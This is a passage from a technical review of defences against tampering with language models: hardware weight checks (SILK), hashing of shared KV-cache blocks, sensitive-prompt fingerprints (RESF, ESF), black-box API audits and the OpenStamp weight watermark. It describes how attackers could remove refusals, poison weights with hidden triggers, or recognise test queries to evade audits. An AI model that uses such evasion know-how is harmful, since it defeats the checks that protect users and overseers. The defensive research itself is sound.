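A circuit called the guard sits just before the arithmetic circuits and recomputes the check on each unit as it streams in. A random change passes a 36-bit check with probability 2^−36, about one in 69 billion. An attacker who knows the design and searches for favourable changes can raise that probability by a factor of up to 512, so a unit must pass more than this check before the accelerator uses it.

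The checks form a chain, so changing one unit also disturbs the checks on the units that follow. The guard waits for further checks to pass before it admits a unit to the computation. The accelerator can then start work, but it writes out no results until authentication is complete. For weights, authentication includes checking a separate 128-bit tag on each 8-KiB segment. These tags account for SILK's 0.2 percent of extra data.

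The guard also limits the number of failures, because each failed attempt gives an attacker another guess. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require such a limit for HMAC too. SILK allows 64 failures per key slot, so with a confirmation depth of one, an attacker's chance of getting altered weights into the computation is at most about 64 × 2^−36 = 2^−30, or one in a billion. Deeper confirmation lowers the chance but takes longer:

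| Design | Chance of admitting a forgery | Extra time, worst case | Buffer per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILK, depth 1 | 2^−30 | 2.4% | 1 KiB |
| SILK, depth 2 | 2^−61 | 3.2% | 1.5 KiB |
| SILK, depth 4 | about 2^−122 | 4.6% | 2.5 KiB |
| One tag per segment, checked before use | about 2^−122 | 3.1% | 32 KiB |

At the greatest depth, SILK is slower than an ordinary MAC on each segment, but it needs less than a tenth of the buffer. SILK is faster than designs that tag every small block. At depth 1, it added 0.41 to 1.07 percent to the time taken to read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.19 to 2.74 percent for small-block designs of similar strength.

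The guard and its memory take up 25 percent as much area as the small accelerator used in the tests. SILK is also poorly suited to reading weights out of order, because the guard has to start from the beginning of a chain. Fetching a random 512-byte piece required reading 8.7 times as much data, and took 5.3 times as long, as it did with a tag on every 256 bytes.

All these overheads come from simulations and circuit designs, not a manufactured chip. The forgery probabilities are also calculated. Successful forgeries would be too rare to observe with full-length checks, so Qi and colleagues tested the chain with checks of 4 to 8 bits, and the results agreed with their formula.

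The earlier version did run on a programmable chip, where it checked 725 megabytes per second. Generating a token requires reading every weight, so at that rate a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights would need almost ten seconds per token. The newer guard handles 4 to 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 to 9.6 gigabytes per second at the 600 megahertz used in the circuit estimates. The top speed assumes a faster cryptographic circuit whose timing Qi and colleagues have not yet verified. Data-centre GPUs read memory at terabytes per second, so SILK is currently better suited to phones and other small devices.

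SILK blocks altered weights but does not repair them. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also hides keyed check bits in the weights, but uses an error-correcting code that can restore the original values. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 160 targeted bit flips reduced accuracy on the MMLU test from 70 to 37 percent, and the code restored it to 70. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim a cryptographic guarantee. The hidden bits also survived ten rounds of fine-tuning on two image classifiers at ordinary learning rates, which is more useful for repair than for tamper evidence. The method needs more spare room than 4-bit weights offer.

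### Activations and the KV cache

An attacker can change a model's answer without changing its weights, because the answer also depends on the activations and KV cache that the model computes as it runs. The KV cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at every attention layer, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. Altering the cache can change how the model processes the conversation so far.

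A publisher cannot add checks to these numbers in advance, so SILK adds them while the model runs. The tests used a 32-bit check for every 256 bytes, so a random change would go undetected about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Where possible, SILK stores check bits by choosing between two codes for the same value. The 4-bit NVFP4 format, for example, has both +0 and −0, so SILK can switch between them without changing the arithmetic. When it runs out of such codes, SILK uses low-order bits, which introduces a small error. Low-order bits held 85.4 percent of the check data in an 8-bit KV cache but only 1.9 percent in an NVFP4 one.

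The errors had little effect on the two Qwen2.5 models that Qi and colleagues tested, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On 900 school maths problems per model, adding checks to the 8-bit cache reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Using predetermined bits reduced it by 3.6 or 9.1 points, depending on their positions. In all 120 trials, the models also retrieved a password hidden in a long text of up to about 32,000 tokens. In the simulations, protecting activations and the cache made attention take 0.56 to 1.50 percent longer.

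### Hashing shared cache blocks

Damage to the KV cache can spread from one user to others. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens each. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, they all read a single copy of that text's blocks. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, April 2026) tested what happens when one bit in a shared block flips.

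In each of 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, software flipped one bit but left the weights intact. At least one response changed in 2,075 of the trials. Most of the altered responses were still fluent, so a user would have had no reason to suspect a fault. For example, one response had suggested "Hydrogen" or "Helium" as a name for an atom, and after the flip it suggested "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Requests that began with different text were unaffected. The share of altered responses did not decline over 100 successive requests.

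As a remedy, Yamamoto and Matsuura compute a SHA-256 hash of each shared block when it is complete and check it every time a new request reuses the block. If the hashes differ, vLLM discards the block and computes it again. The check caught all 120 flips in their test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. A bit that flips after the check but before the GPU reads the block can still affect one batch of requests. The hash uses no secret key, so it offers little protection against someone who can rewrite both the block and its stored hash.

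The check did not measurably slow the model, but Yamamoto and Matsuura tested it with one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On a server with a separate GPU, each check would copy about 2.25 mebibytes (MiB) per block to the processor. For a shared opening of 4,000 tokens, that is about 560 MiB per request, which is unlikely to be negligible.

Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can hit a chosen shared block with Rowhammer. The vLLM maintainers declined the proposed patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Yamamoto and Matsuura did not test whether flipping a bit in the blocks for a safety instruction could weaken a model's refusals.

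Ordinary software bugs already corrupt the cache. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 29 past bugs in vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, and found 8 new ones. In one vLLM bug, a request overwrote part of a shared block, so later requests read the wrong word. A hash check on reuse should catch that. In another, vLLM marked a block as ready without loading its contents. A hash computed from that block would match every time, because the contents were already wrong when the hash was computed. KVGuard is meant to find such bugs during development, not to detect tampering in a running service.

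### What SILK assumes

SILK's guarantee depends on a trusted chip, the hardware root of trust, to keep the key secret, authenticate the model at loading and reject outdated versions. Qi and colleagues also trust the guard and everything after it. They assume that an attacker may know the design and read the weights, but does not have the key and learns only whether each attempt passed. Their analysis leaves out key theft, faults inside the guard, information leaks through power use or timing, and models that were already malicious when the publisher approved them.

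SILK protects all the weights, so it works without identifying which ones are responsible for refusal, but someone with the key has to add new checks after every authorised update. As with DeepiSign-G, either each device needs its own key and its own copy of the weights, or many devices share a key that an attacker might extract from one of them. An attacker who cannot forge a check may still be able to disable the model by repeatedly corrupting its weights, because the guard blocks the corrupted weights each time.

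SILK protects a model only on a chip that enforces the check. Hardware without this guard ignores the check bits and runs the model like any other quantised model, so someone who copies the model can remove its refusals and run the altered version there.

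## Test prompts that expose a changed model behind an API: RESF

SILK and the other checks on stored weights run on the machine that holds the model. Without hardware attestation, customers of a hosted model usually have to use the text the API returns to judge whether the model has changed.

Random sampling makes it hard to detect a changed model from its answers. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the service picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, which makes the choice more random. An untouched model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer does not prove that the model has changed.

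*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) looks for prompts whose answers reveal tampering despite this randomness. Such prompts are sensitive fingerprints, chosen because the model's answers to them shift when the weights change. Ownership fingerprints have the opposite purpose, so the model's answers to them must stay the same after a modification.

### Sensitive inputs for image classifiers

Sensitive fingerprints began with the inputs that He and colleagues chose to make the derivative of a classifier's outputs *f* with respect to its weights *W* large. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this derivative to a single score for each input *x*:

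*S*(*x*) = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖².

The derivative has one entry for each pair of output and weight, and the score is the sum of the squared entries. A program starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels to raise the score, while keeping the picture close to the original so that the host does not notice the test.

A single picture cannot cover all the weights. If a neuron outputs zero for a picture, a small change to the weights that multiply that output has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore build a set of pictures, adding at each step the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

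Fewer than ten pictures were enough to detect changes reliably even when the service returned only its top label, and fewer than three were enough when it also returned probabilities or several labels. There were no false alarms. However, He and colleagues maximised sensitivity only to the last layer's weights, arguing that every known attack altered that layer.

### How RESF chooses its prompts

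Hu and colleagues want prompts for which a change in the weights would alter the probabilities of the next token as much as possible. They measure the difference between the old and new probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger when samples from the two are easier to tell apart. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL divergence ≈ ½ Δᵀ*F*Δ,

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the probabilities respond to each weight and each pair of weights. The owner does not know Δ in advance, and *F* is expensive to compute for a large model.

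They use entropy as a cheaper substitute. Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token *y*:

*H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ln *p*(*y*|*x*).

It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. RESF's sensitivity score is the length of the gradient of this entropy with respect to the weights θ:

*S*(*x*) = ‖∇_θ *H*(*x*)‖.

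A high score means that some small change in the weights would make the model noticeably more or less decided. But a prompt that already leaves the model undecided would produce varying answers without any tampering. The search therefore subtracts a penalty for entropy and maximises

*J*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) − λ*H*(*x*),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal prompt is one to which the untouched model almost always gives the same answer, but a slightly altered model might not.

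Both parts of the formula improve detection. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a single prompt optimised with the full formula detected full fine-tuning on poisoned data 89.4 percent of the time. The rate was 64.3 percent for prompts optimised only for sensitivity and 42.9 percent for prompts optimised only for low entropy.

The search starts from 20 random tokens and needs full access to the original model. Making 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two data-centre GPUs. After that, anyone with the prompts and recorded probabilities can run the check through the API.

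### Separating tampering from a changed temperature

A host may have a legitimate reason to use a different temperature than the owner did when recording the answers. Hu and colleagues therefore send the same prompt up to 100 times and apply two tests to the first tokens of the answers.

One test looks for tokens that the owner did not record. The owner lists the tokens to which the original model gives a probability above 1 percent, at a fairly high temperature of 0.7. An untouched model will sometimes return an unlisted token, so the test raises an alarm only if one appears suspiciously early. For example, if the unlisted tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 percent, an untouched model has about a 1 percent chance of returning one within the first 11 queries, so an unlisted token that appears by then triggers the alarm.

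The other test compares how often the listed tokens appear. A change of temperature can alter their probabilities *p_i* only in a particular way:

*q_i* = *p_i*^β / Σ *p_j*^β.

Halving the temperature, for example, makes β equal to 2. If the recorded probabilities of "Yes", "Sure" and "No" are 60, 30 and 10 percent, they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Whatever the temperature, "Yes" remains the most likely answer. The program finds the β that best fits the observed answers, then uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic to measure the remaining mismatch:

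χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

Suppose 100 queries return "Yes" 30 times, "Sure" 60 times and "No" 10 times. The best available fit is β = 1, which predicts 60, 30 and 10, so χ² is 900/60 + 900/30 + 0 = 45. The alarm threshold here is about 15. It is that high because the program repeats the test after every query from the 30th to the 100th, and each repetition could raise a false alarm.

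### Detection rates and false alarms

Hu and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, which were either all ordinary or included 500 with a hidden trigger. They also quantised the models and swapped them for one another. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the models.

| Change to the model | Detected with one prompt | Detected with five prompts |
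|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary data | 75.3–87.7% | 99.99–100% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, ordinary data | 32.0–64.1% | 97.8–99.99% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, poisoned data | 34.9–55.0% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 37.9–82.3% | 97.0–99.99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 62.1–86.4% | 99.99–100% |
| Replacement by another model | 64.3–93.3% | 99.99–100% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.24–1.52% | 0.01–0.54% |

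The paper's headline detection rate under minimal LoRA fine-tuning, up to 98.80 percent, comes from testing Qwen2.5-0.5B after ten training steps on poisoned data. Reaching that rate takes five prompts, while a single prompt detected the same change 37.65 percent of the time. Each prompt may need 100 queries, so a five-prompt check can take 500.

Methods designed for classifiers detected far fewer changes than RESF. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with poisoned LoRA fine-tuning, one RESF prompt detected 42.3 percent of the changes. Adapted versions of two classifier methods, PublicCheck and the one by He and colleagues, each detected about 12 percent. RESF's test detected 14.2 percent when used with prompts that were not optimised for sensitivity.

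Higher temperatures cause more false alarms because they make unlisted tokens more likely. On untouched models, the false alarm rate rose from 0.03 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to 2.12 percent at 1.0. Lower temperatures make tampering harder to detect, but at 0.1, five prompts still detected at least 84.7 percent of the poisoned models.

The results for five prompts are hard to explain. Hu and colleagues describe the test for one prompt but not how they combine several. If an alarm from any one of the five counted as a detection, and the prompts worked independently, detection after ten training steps would rise from 37.65 to about 91 percent, but the reported rate is 98.80. False alarms on an unchanged model would rise from 1.52 to about 7 percent, but the reported rate falls to 0.54. Requiring a majority of prompts to agree would reduce false alarms but also lower detection to about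 28 percent.

ESF, an earlier method from the same group, has a related puzzle in its results. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt and raises an alarm if the suspect model returns any other. The paper reports detecting at least 99.2 percent of changes with five prompts, and no false alarms as long as the host's sampling was no looser than the recorded settings. With looser sampling, false alarms reached 11.2 percent for one prompt but only 2.8 percent for five. This drop is puzzling because one failed prompt is enough to trigger an alarm, so a group that includes a randomly chosen prompt cannot raise fewer false alarms than that prompt would alone.

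Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the single-prompt results are the safer guide to how well the methods work. Those results still show that the methods are sensitive to small changes. Neither paper tested an edit designed to remove refusals.

### Two guarantees that fail as printed

Hu and colleagues also offer mathematical guarantees. The first limits how often an untouched model's answer differs from its most likely token, *y**:

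Pr[answer ≠ *y**] ≤ *H* / ln |*V*|,

where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Consider a model that is split evenly between two tokens. Its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formula limits the probability of a different answer to 5.8 percent, but the true probability is 50 percent.

The proof chooses the wrong worst case. For a given entropy, spreading the leftover probability evenly over all the other tokens leaves the least probability outside *y**, because an even spread produces a lot of entropy from a small remainder. The proof treats this arrangement as the one that leaves the most.

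A correct limit is easy to derive. Entropy is an average of −ln *p* over the possible tokens, and no token has a smaller −ln *p* than the most likely one, whose probability is *p**. Hence *H* ≥ −ln *p**, which gives

Pr[answer ≠ *y**] ≤ 1 − e^(−*H*).

For the evenly split model, this gives exactly 50 percent. Lower entropy still means steadier answers, so the entropy penalty makes sense. But for a vocabulary of this size, the real limit is up to about 12 times as high as the printed one. The error does not affect the measured false-alarm rates, which come from a test that accepts any token on the owner's list.

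The other guarantee concerns detection. It states that if tampering changes the weights by a total distance η, the probability of the most likely token falls to at most

*p** − η‖*G*‖ + ½*L*η².

*G* is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights, and *L* limits how fast the gradient can change. This is true only if the weights move in exactly the opposite direction to *G*. For a change Δ in any other direction, the middle term should be *G* · Δ:

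*p** + *G* · Δ + ½*L*η².

A change at right angles to *G* makes this term zero, and a change along *G* makes it positive, so the token can become more likely. The proof assumes that the adversary picks the direction that lowers the probability most, but someone who wants to hide a change has no reason to do that.

In a model with 500 million weights, *G* · Δ is typically about 22,000 times smaller than η‖*G*‖ when Δ points in a random direction. Fine-tuning does not move weights at random, so we can infer little from this ratio about how often RESF would detect it. But no theorem guarantees that RESF will detect every change of a given size, so the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

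### Sensitive queries are easier to recognise

A host that recognises a test query can return the answer the original model would have given. RESF's raw prompts are very easy to recognise because they are strings of unrelated tokens, with an average perplexity of 5,729, compared with 21.67 for ordinary text of the same length. Hu and colleagues reduce the perplexity to 32.19 by scattering the tokens through 100 tokens of natural text, but they give no detection rates for these disguised prompts. Bai and colleagues tested ESF prompts constrained to stay close to natural text. One prompt detected 27.6 percent of changes and five detected 93.4 percent. Without that constraint, the lowest rates in their main tests were 43.4 percent for one prompt and 99.2 percent for five.

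In November 2026, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They define an input's sensitivity as the probability that a modification, drawn from some chosen range of modifications, changes the model's answer to it. The sensitivity gap Δ is the average sensitivity of test inputs minus that of genuine ones. (Here Δ is a single number, not a change in weights.) Then

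total variation distance ≥ |Δ|

best balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2.

Total variation distance measures how different two sets of inputs are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of test inputs that the host identifies correctly and the share of genuine inputs that it identifies correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

If two sets of inputs have a total variation distance of *t*, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most *t*. Sensitivity is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and a gap of Δ in average sensitivity requires a distance of at least |Δ|. For SDBF, one of the tested methods, modifications changed the labels of 49.4 percent of test images and 7.1 percent of genuine ones. The gap is 0.423, so the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.423) /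 2, or 71.1 percent.

The theorem gives only a minimum for how accurately the images can be recognised. The method of He et al. had a gap of 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of 52.9 percent, yet its images were among the easiest to recognise. Hoque et al. conclude that much of what makes the images recognisable comes from traces left by the generation process, not from sensitivity itself. Better generation methods might remove those traces, but they would not lower accuracy below the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

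### What recognition does to the number of queries

Hoque and colleagues tested five fingerprinting methods on three network architectures and three image datasets. They made 30 modified models for each of the nine pairings of architecture and dataset, or 270 in all. When the host knew which method the owner was using, its detectors reached an average AUC of at least 0.989 for every method. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen test image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one.

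They then calculated how many queries an owner would need for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least ten changed labels.

| Images sent | Labels changed, host not filtering | Labels changed, host filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
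| He and colleagues' method | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| Genuine images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Without filtering, observing ten changed labels would take about 20 SDBF images on average, compared with about 140 ordinary images. With filtering, it would take far fewer ordinary images than SDBF images.

The host did less well when it did not know the owner's method. A detector trained on the other four methods recognised only 54.4 percent of PublicCheck images and 65.7 percent of MiSentry ones. In the owner's best case, the host had prepared for MiSentry but the owner used PublicCheck, and 66 queries were enough. An owner could therefore benefit from keeping the method secret, though the other three methods were still easy to recognise.

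Test images that the host recognised less often were also worse at revealing tampering. When Hoque and colleagues tightened MiSentry's limit on the entropy of the model's output, the share of images the host recognised fell from 95.0 to 72.4 percent, and the share that revealed tampering fell from 26.8 to 17.6 percent. They also designed MAZE, a method with stricter limits. The host recognised 60.5 percent of its images, but MAZE left about a quarter of them unaltered. The altered images changed label 7.19 percent of the time, hardly more often than genuine images, and even without any filtering, an owner would need 216 of them.

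All these experiments used image classifiers that return only a label. Hoque and colleagues cite ESF and RESF but did not test them, so the query counts do not apply to language models. The theorem's reasoning still applies, because it needs only a score between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a prompt exposes a modification.

### Ranking answers to ordinary prompts

If test queries must look ordinary to be safe, an auditor could send ordinary ones and analyse the answers more carefully. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this for models whose weights are public. They send the API 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, once each, and run the genuine model themselves to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

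They score every answer by looking up the genuine model's rank for each token and averaging the logarithms of these ranks. An answer made entirely of the model's top choices scores zero, and less expected tokens raise the score. The API's answer then gets a percentile among the local ones, such as 0.30 if it scores higher than 30 of the 100.

When the API runs the genuine model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the *n* percentiles in increasing order, *r_1* to *r_n*, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

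ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r_i*]².

A large value suggests that the model is different. The test can also detect a provider that uses the wrong model for only some requests, though this is harder.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden prompt that encouraged harmful answers. For 4-bit quantisation it was between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the model, and for 8-bit quantisation it was at most 0.13. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, whether harmful or harmless, within the first pass through the data. That result matters most for tamper evidence, because 500 examples is a small training run and the audit prompts were not tailored to it.

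Results from commercial services were harder to interpret. For Llama 3.2 3B, answers from the providers Nebius and Novita differed significantly from the local model's in 96 and 99 percent of trials, respectively. The test flagged the genuine model in only 6 to 9 percent of trials when it ran on another type of GPU, so hardware alone does not explain the providers' results. But the providers might have used different sampling settings or a different system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) without changing the weights.

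Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a provider that knows how it works. They expect such a provider to have trouble singling out ordinary prompts, but suggest it might still reroute the prompts most likely to expose a changed model.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes an audit meant to distinguish dishonest substitution from honest variation. It targets a provider that answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few answers that stand out from the rest.

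The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and calculates how surprising the answer is. At position *t*, the surprise *s_t* is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. *H_t* is the surprise expected at that position and σ_t² is its variance. The score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s_t* − *H_t*) / √(Σσ_t²).

A score near zero is typical, and a score above 3 is very unusual. Since the auditor does not know the provider's real settings, the program picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. This removes most of any shift that the answers share. The program then counts the answers that still score above 3.

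To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts, penalties for repeated words and levels of numerical precision. For each, they found the number of unusual answers that honest batches exceed no more than 5 percent of the time. They used the highest of these numbers as the limit, which came to between 5 and 8 out of 200. When they left the repetition penalties out of these configurations, the audit wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service 26.9 percent of the time.

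The RESF audit had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 services that appeared to run Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it honestly. When a different model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. With the same allowance for honest variation, the rank-based test never detected substitution at this rate. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

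The audit was worst at detecting the model most similar to the claimed one. That model, Qwen3.6-27B, is the release before Qwen3.8-27B, and the audit detected it only 33 to 42 percent of the time in short answers. In long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected it at most 7 percent of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests. A fine-tuned copy of the claimed model would probably be even more similar, but Mei and colleagues did not test one.

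The audit is also poorly suited to detecting a host that uses one altered model for every request, because the change would affect the whole batch and the temperature adjustment might absorb much of it. Quantised models mostly pass by design, since the honest configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Conversely, 79 to 99 percent of the time, the audit flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, although the weights may have been intact.

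### Comparing a service with its own past

All these methods require somebody to have the original weights, and customers of a closed model don't have them. They can still record how the service behaves now and check later whether it has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way for an ordinary user to do this using the first token of each answer. The check detects changes to the system prompt as well as to the weights, so the user could not tell from an alarm which had changed.

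Some services also report the logarithms of the token probabilities, which give far more information than a sampled word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that one arbitrary input token and one output token were enough to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. This makes the method useful for monitoring a service that promises a fixed version, but like any check against recorded outputs, it cannot detect changes made before the recording.

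## Ownership marks built to survive modification: OpenStamp

Most marks on models are meant to prove ownership, so unlike RESF's prompts, they have to survive modification, as the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes. Training a large model is expensive, and people who copy one often modify it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases from 2024. Llama3-V turned out to derive from another team's model without credit, and its makers withdrew it after public scrutiny. An anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and it proved to be a leaked proprietary model. A fragile mark would not help these owners much, since a little fine-tuning breaks it.

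*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) sets two requirements for identifying a model by its inherent features. A modified copy should closely resemble the original, and an unrelated model should not, even if it has the same architecture. By this standard, an ideal ownership mark gives the same result for an intact model and a tampered one. But real marks weaken under some changes, so a verifier might hope to use the weakening as evidence of tampering.

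### How OpenStamp puts a signal into text

Most text watermarks adjust the choice of each token as the model writes. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch that step off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) describes a way to put the adjustment into the weights instead.

They change only the unembedding matrix *U*, the last one in the model, which turns the internal state *h* into a score for every token. Adding a fixed matrix Δ*W* to *U* gives

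(*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*, where Δ*W* = *GSP*.

Three smaller steps make up Δ*W*:

- *P* converts the internal state so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. This helps the signal survive paraphrasing.
- *S* uses the converted state to choose among 254 lists of tokens.
- *G* raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists. A secret key determines the lists, each of which holds about a quarter of the vocabulary.

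In most of the tests, the boost adds 1 to a token's score, which multiplies its odds against an unboosted token by *e*, or about 2.72. If one list applies and its tokens would normally have a combined probability of 25 percent, the boost raises that to 0.25*e* / (0.25*e* + 0.75), or about 47.5 percent. In practice *S* blends several lists, so the effect is less clear-cut.

To test a text, the developer calculates how much more likely the marked model was to write it than the original model:

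Λ = Σ ln [*p*_marked(token) / *p*_original(token)].

In the example, each token on the list adds 0.64 to the total and every other token subtracts 0.36. A text of 64 tokens would score about 7.6 on average if it came from the marked model and about −6.9 if it came from the original. Bakshi and colleagues divide the total by the text's length so that one threshold works for any length. They can compute the score without knowing the prompt.

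The developer has to keep the original *U* secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover Δ*W*. OpenStamp therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer to run the test.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with three other watermarks embedded in model weights. Unremovable gives the model a fixed random preference for some tokens, GaussMark adds random noise to part of the network, and KGW Distilled trains a model to imitate another model whose output carries an ordinary text watermark. On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9 percent of marked texts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At similar text quality, Unremovable detected about 87 percent, and GaussMark and KGW Distilled detected 45 to 55 percent.

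The next test used modified models and stronger settings for the rival marks. The table gives detection rates for Llama-2-7B, again with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The fine-tuning was one pass through Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers.

| Mark | Unmodified | 8-bit | 4-bit | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
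| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| KGW Distilled | 98.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

Quantisation made almost no difference to OpenStamp. Fine-tuning hardly affected it in news text but weakened it in answers to instructions, which are most of what chatbot users see. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's detection rate for these answers fell to 45.4 percent, below Unremovable's 58.9 percent.

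A follow-up in November 2026 found a much larger drop. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested OpenStamp on texts of 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the original experiments. They counted a text as marked if Λ was at least ln 100, or about 4.6. This threshold limits false alarms on text from the original model to 1 percent. For such text, the average of *e*^Λ is exactly 1, because

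Σ *p*_original · (*p*_marked / *p*_original) = Σ *p*_marked = 1,

so *e*^Λ can reach 100 in at most one text in 100. The limit does not cover text by people or other models, which may score differently.

| Modification | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning (removing 30% of the weights) | 90.8% | 85.6% |
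| 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text | 28.8% | 11.6% |

None of the 500 texts from each original model caused a false alarm. With samples of this size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 percent.

Shekhar and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning damages the mark so much more than pruning does. Let *d* be the mark's effect on the token scores and *r* the modification's effect. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately the covariance of *d* and *r*, which is negative when the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the mark favours. After fine-tuning, the predicted changes were −0.216 for Llama and −0.182 for Mistral, and the measured changes were −0.211 and −0.167. Over 64 tokens, Llama's loss is about 13.5, nearly three times the detection threshold. Pruning and quantisation reduce the evidence by at most about 0.01 per token. Ordinary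 web text does not favour the marked tokens, so training on it presumably undoes the bias.

Shekhar and colleagues also tried to use their theory to guarantee a limit on the rate of missed detections, but the limit was 100 percent in every case, so it is not useful.

### What a weakened mark tells a verifier

An owner who collects several texts could notice that the mark has faded. Out of 20 texts from the intact Llama model, about 19 should pass the test, but only about 6 should pass after the LoRA fine-tuning. A random text from the fine-tuned model still scores higher than a random text from the unmarked original 97.5 percent of the time for Llama and 93.0 percent for Mistral. A lower threshold would therefore recover many of the missed texts but cause more false alarms.

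The mark is much less useful as evidence of tampering, because its strength evidently does not show how much of the model has changed, or where. Pruning 30 percent of the weights barely affected the mark, while the LoRA training nearly erased it without changing the marked layer. A weaker signal may not even mean that the weights have changed. When Bakshi and colleagues had another model paraphrase the marked texts, detection fell to 90.7 percent for Llama and 79.1 percent for Mistral.

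Neither team measured refusals. Someone could remove them with an edit that leaves the signal strong, and harmless instruction training can weaken the signal.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, come closer by building an ownership mark from refusal. They calculate a refusal direction, as Chu and colleagues did, average it over the middle layers, and measure how closely it matches a known model's. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

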